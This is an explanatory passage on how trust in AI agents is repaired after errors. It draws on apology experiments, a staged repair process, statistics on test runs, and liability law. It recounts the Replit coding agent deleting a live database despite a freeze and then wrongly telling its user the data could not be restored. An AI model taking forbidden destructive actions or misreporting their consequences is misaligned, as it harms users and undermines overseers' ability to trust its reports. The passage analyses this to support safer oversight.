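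Who corrects an AI's mistake also affects trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly bot named Drew, which made a false health claim, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot later corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the web page's. Sen and Lee conclude that chatbots should correct their own mistakes. The experiment had no group in which Drew made no mistake, so it can't show how much the error itself reduced trust.

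The ratings are reasonable if Drew can detect its own errors. But the researchers scripted both the error and the correction, so Drew was no better at finding mistakes in one group than in another. An agent that corrects one receipt and misses three others could win trust the same way. The employee needs to know what share of its own errors the agent catches, which a single correction doesn't show.

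*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared compensation, apology, explanation, denial and silence, and found that compensation did best. It raised trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and reduced discomfort. Compensation also reduces the person's loss, even if their trust doesn't change.

Most of this evidence comes from people's ratings immediately after short experiments with robots, many of them shown on a screen. An employee who uses an agent every week has more to lose than the participants did, and more time to find out whether anything has changed.

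### Why successful repair can be a problem

Restoring trust is good only if the AI deserves it. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 people judged a simulated AI's labels for shapes or animals, some familiar and some unfamiliar. The AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Just before it improved, each group saw an apology, a denial, a promise, a notice of a model update, or no message.

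The AI was equally accurate for every group, but trust recovered by different amounts. The update notice raised trust above its starting level. The apology came next, followed by the promise and no message, and denial did worst. At most one of these levels of trust can have matched what the AI deserved, and a period of bad labels is hardly a reason to trust an AI more than before. Warranted trust would fall if the AI became less able, but a message that raises trust by itself would do so even if the AI had not improved.

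Suppose an update has made the expense agent get 20% of claims wrong, and the agent apologises so well that the employee goes back to approving claims unchecked. If a wrong claim costs $200, the errors cost an average of $40 per claim. A six-minute check that costs $4 and catches 80% of errors would reduce that to $12, including the cost of the check, so the apology has cost the employee $28 per claim.

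Another experiment, *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), compared the effects of messages and good work. In each of 60 rounds, people chose whether to let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. Each round introduced a new robot, and every robot had a 75% chance of success. From these choices, the researchers estimated how often people moved between high and low trust after a robot had delivered on its own.

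| Outcome and message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

One successful delivery rebuilt low trust about twice as often as the best message. The most effective messages were the long explanations, which also said that staff had cleaned a dirty camera lens or were fixing a power-saving mode. No such repair affected the next robot, which was just as likely to fail. The estimates come from only 16 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

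Denial protected high trust best here but did worst in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, probably because people in that experiment could see that the AI had called a rectangle a circle, whereas people here couldn't check the robot's claim that nobody had been there to receive the medicine. If so, false denials protect trust best when people are least able to detect them. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

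Words may still help, because people sometimes lose too much trust. In the group that saw no message, trust only partly recovered even though the AI was accurate again, and an employee who gives up a good agent after one error loses the time it would have saved. A true and specific explanation can keep trust from falling too far, as the firefighting robot's did. It can also be more useful than an apology, since an agent that says "I misread handwritten sevens" tells the employee which entries to check.

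An apology is evidence that an AI will behave better only if an AI that wasn't going to improve would be less likely to apologise. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Apology to Action* with four models that played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round had ended, let each apologise, and asked both for their next move.

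The link between apologising and then cooperating varied by model. After defecting against a cooperative opponent, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated about 73% of the time when it apologised and 41% when it didn't. After both sides had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated about 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it didn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised after almost every defection and then nearly always cooperated.

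In a second experiment, the models could also compensate their opponents by taking over some of their penalty points. After one-sided defections, GPT-5.5 compensated its opponent in 29 of 30 cases and cooperated in all 29. Mistral compensated in all 30 and cooperated in 18. Claude compensated in 14 and cooperated in five. Losing points in a game has no real consequence for a model, so compensation means less here than a refund from a company. The models also played only against copies of themselves and chose whether to apologise, so the figures don't show that apologies had any effect. But they suggest that an employee can't interpret an agent's apology without knowing how that model behaves after apologising.

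A language model's apology doesn't change the model. The model's next claim will be no more reliable than the last unless somebody corrects the software or the agent stores the lesson where it will read it again.

### A repair that removes the cause

The alternative is to repair the arrangement first and let trust follow. Suppose the employee told the expense agent to hold a claim for approval, but it filed the claim and included the hotel bill twice. A full repair would go as follows.

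1. *Stop and contain.* The employer withdraws the agent's access to the filing system, recalls the claim and looks for other claims with the same fault.
2. *Disclose.* The employer tells the finance office and anyone else affected what happened and what is still unknown. It also tells the vendor, which warns other customers.
3. *Find the cause from records.* Somebody reconstructs what the agent received and did.
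4. *Fix the cause.* The vendor or employer changes whatever let the failure happen.
5. *Narrow permissions.* The agent keeps only the access it needs for work that it can still do safely.
6. *Test.* The tester runs the failed case, variations on it and ordinary claims that used to go well, since a fix can break something else.
7. *Restore in steps.* The agent regains each permission when the evidence supports it.

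When the AI misreads a taxi fare, the employee can just correct the amount and note what kind of receipt it was. The full sequence is needed only for failures that did significant harm, or would if they happened again.

The records matter because several causes can produce the same failure. The instruction to hold the claim may have dropped out of the text the agent was working from during a long session, or the agent may have had the instruction and filed anyway. The employee may also have pressed "approve" without reading the request. An apology would sound much the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the software could repeat the instruction at each step. In the second, the filing system could refuse claims without approval. In the third, the agent could make fewer and clearer requests.

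To tell these causes apart, the employer needs the exact instructions the agent received, the version of the model and its software, each action with its time and result, and each approval with the approver's name. The agent's own account can help the employer decide where to look, but like a model's other explanations, it may leave out what caused the action.

With these records, the vendor can also replay the situation. One replay without the failure proves little because agents vary from run to run. If the agent files early in 6 of 20 replays, the failure recurs often enough for the vendor to study, and a fix should reduce that number.

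Adding "never file without approval" to the agent's instructions still relies on the agent to comply, and it has already ignored one such instruction. A filing system that rejects unapproved claims blocks them even if the agent ignores its instructions. If the failure began with an update, the vendor can go back to the previous version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

### How many clean runs are enough?

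After the fix, the employer needs evidence that the agent now fails rarely enough. If it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of getting through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

This gives 59 runs for a failure rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. The last column of the table applies the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, assuming a check costs $4 and catches 80% of errors.

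| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs in a row | Runs needed if the tester allows one failure | The agent can file unchecked if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | $100 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 188 | $200 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | $500 |

The table can also be used to restore permissions in steps. At first the agent only drafts claims, and the employee checks and files them. After 59 clean drafts, the agent can file claims in which an error would cost less than $100. After 119, the limit rises to $200, and after 299 to $500. The tester has to decide before starting whether to allow a failure, because anyone who keeps adding runs until the agent passes will eventually pass a bad agent.

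An agent must be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. One that fails 1% of the time is well inside the 5% limit, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. Using this test instead of relying on words will therefore hold back some agents that deserve more trust. The employer can reduce this problem by running more tests and allowing a failure or two.

The test runs also have to resemble the agent's real work. Fifty-nine attempts at the same Lisbon claim show only that the agent can handle that claim. The tester should use a mixture of claims like the ones the agent will meet, including many of the kind that went wrong, and start again if the vendor changes the model.

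An employee who files one claim a week would need more than a year to collect 59 clean results and nearly six years to collect 299. An employer can collect as many in days by running the agent on old claims with known correct totals, as long as the agent can't look up the answers.

Testing for rare disasters, such as deleting the wrong records, would take far too many runs. It is easier to make the deletion impossible or make sure somebody can undo it.

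### The Replit database

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had been testing the agent and had declared a freeze, during which it was supposed to change nothing. When he questioned it, the agent called the incident "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had run commands without permission, "panicked" when a query came back empty, and ignored his instructions.

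The agent's apology was unusually complete. The agent named the failure, accepted responsibility and described the harm. But it also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which he then recovered himself. If he had believed the agent and started again, its mistake about recovery could have done more damage than the deletion. After a failure, people should check an agent's account of the damage as carefully as its account of the cause.

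heise online's *Artificial intelligence* gives a less dramatic picture of the loss. The data were real but the application was a demonstration, and Lemkin said that he had lost about 100 hours of work. It also identifies a plain cause. Replit was using one database for previews, testing and the live product, so an agent that was only supposed to be developing software could reach live data.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. According to The Stack, the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically and was preparing staging environments, where people can test changes before they go live. Masad also pointed to a one-click way to restore a project, and Fortune reported that Replit was improving its recovery tools and building a mode in which the agent could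 plan but not change anything. NDTV quoted Masad as promising Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem.

Most of these measures match steps in the sequence. Masad acknowledged the failure publicly and promised a refund. Separating the databases removed one cause of the failure and limited what the agent could access, and the planning mode offered a safer level of permission. By July 2026, Replit's *Data recovery* page offered separate ways to restore development and live databases, so customers no longer have to rely on the agent to tell them whether recovery is possible.

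None of this explains why the agent ignored the freeze, which was a question for the post-mortem. The answer still matters, because an agent that ignores one instruction may ignore others that no barrier enforces. Separate databases protect live data even if nobody finds the answer, but only repeated tests could show how often the agent would disobey, for example, an instruction not to email customers.

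Lemkin told Fortune that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey." He also said that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database. His trust seems to have ended up at about the right level, since he could see what the company had changed and had learned not to rely on the agent's reports of its own actions.

### Who can make amends

An AI has no money to repay people with, and a punishment would mean nothing to it. People surveyed by Ashktorab and colleagues rated chatbots' control of and responsibility for what they do at 2.5 out of 7 on average, and about 31% of their written comments pointed to the people who make or use chatbots. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

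That leaves the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built or bought the agent and set its permissions, and the user who instructed it. A sensible rule holds each responsible for what it could have prevented. The developer can change the model's tendency to claim checks it never made. The deployer controls access, logs and backups, so Replit was responsible for fixing the shared database. The employee is responsible for adding a private dinner to the folder.

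This is harder to apply when a person approved the AI's action. If the employee clicked "approve" on the claim with the duplicate hotel bill, the vendor might blame the employee. But people tend to pay less attention as requests pile up, as Anthropic's testers did. A deployer that designs a process in which people will predictably miss errors should bear much of the cost when they do.

Incident reporting helps because a single customer sees too few failures to learn from them. If an agent pays the wrong account once in 10,000 claims, an employer that files 1,000 claims a year will see it about once a decade. Five hundred such employers who pooled their reports would see about 50 cases a year, enough to look for a common cause. Mandatory reporting also gives vendors less reason to keep quiet, because a vendor that discloses a failure no longer stands out from its rivals. The European Union's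 AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it limits that term to grave harm such as deaths or serious damage to property, so a thousand duplicated hotel bills probably wouldn't count.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent failures and to keep records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A company that kept no logs of what its AI agent did could therefore struggle to defend itself.

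The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It wouldn't have covered Lemkin's business database and wouldn't cover an employee who loses money because of a wrong claim. In such cases, much depends on the contract. An employer that buys an expense agent can require the vendor to keep logs for a fixed period, report failures within a set number of days, retest after every update and pay for wrong claims. The employee has no contract with the vendor, so they need the employer to promise not to charge them for errors they couldn't reasonably have caught.
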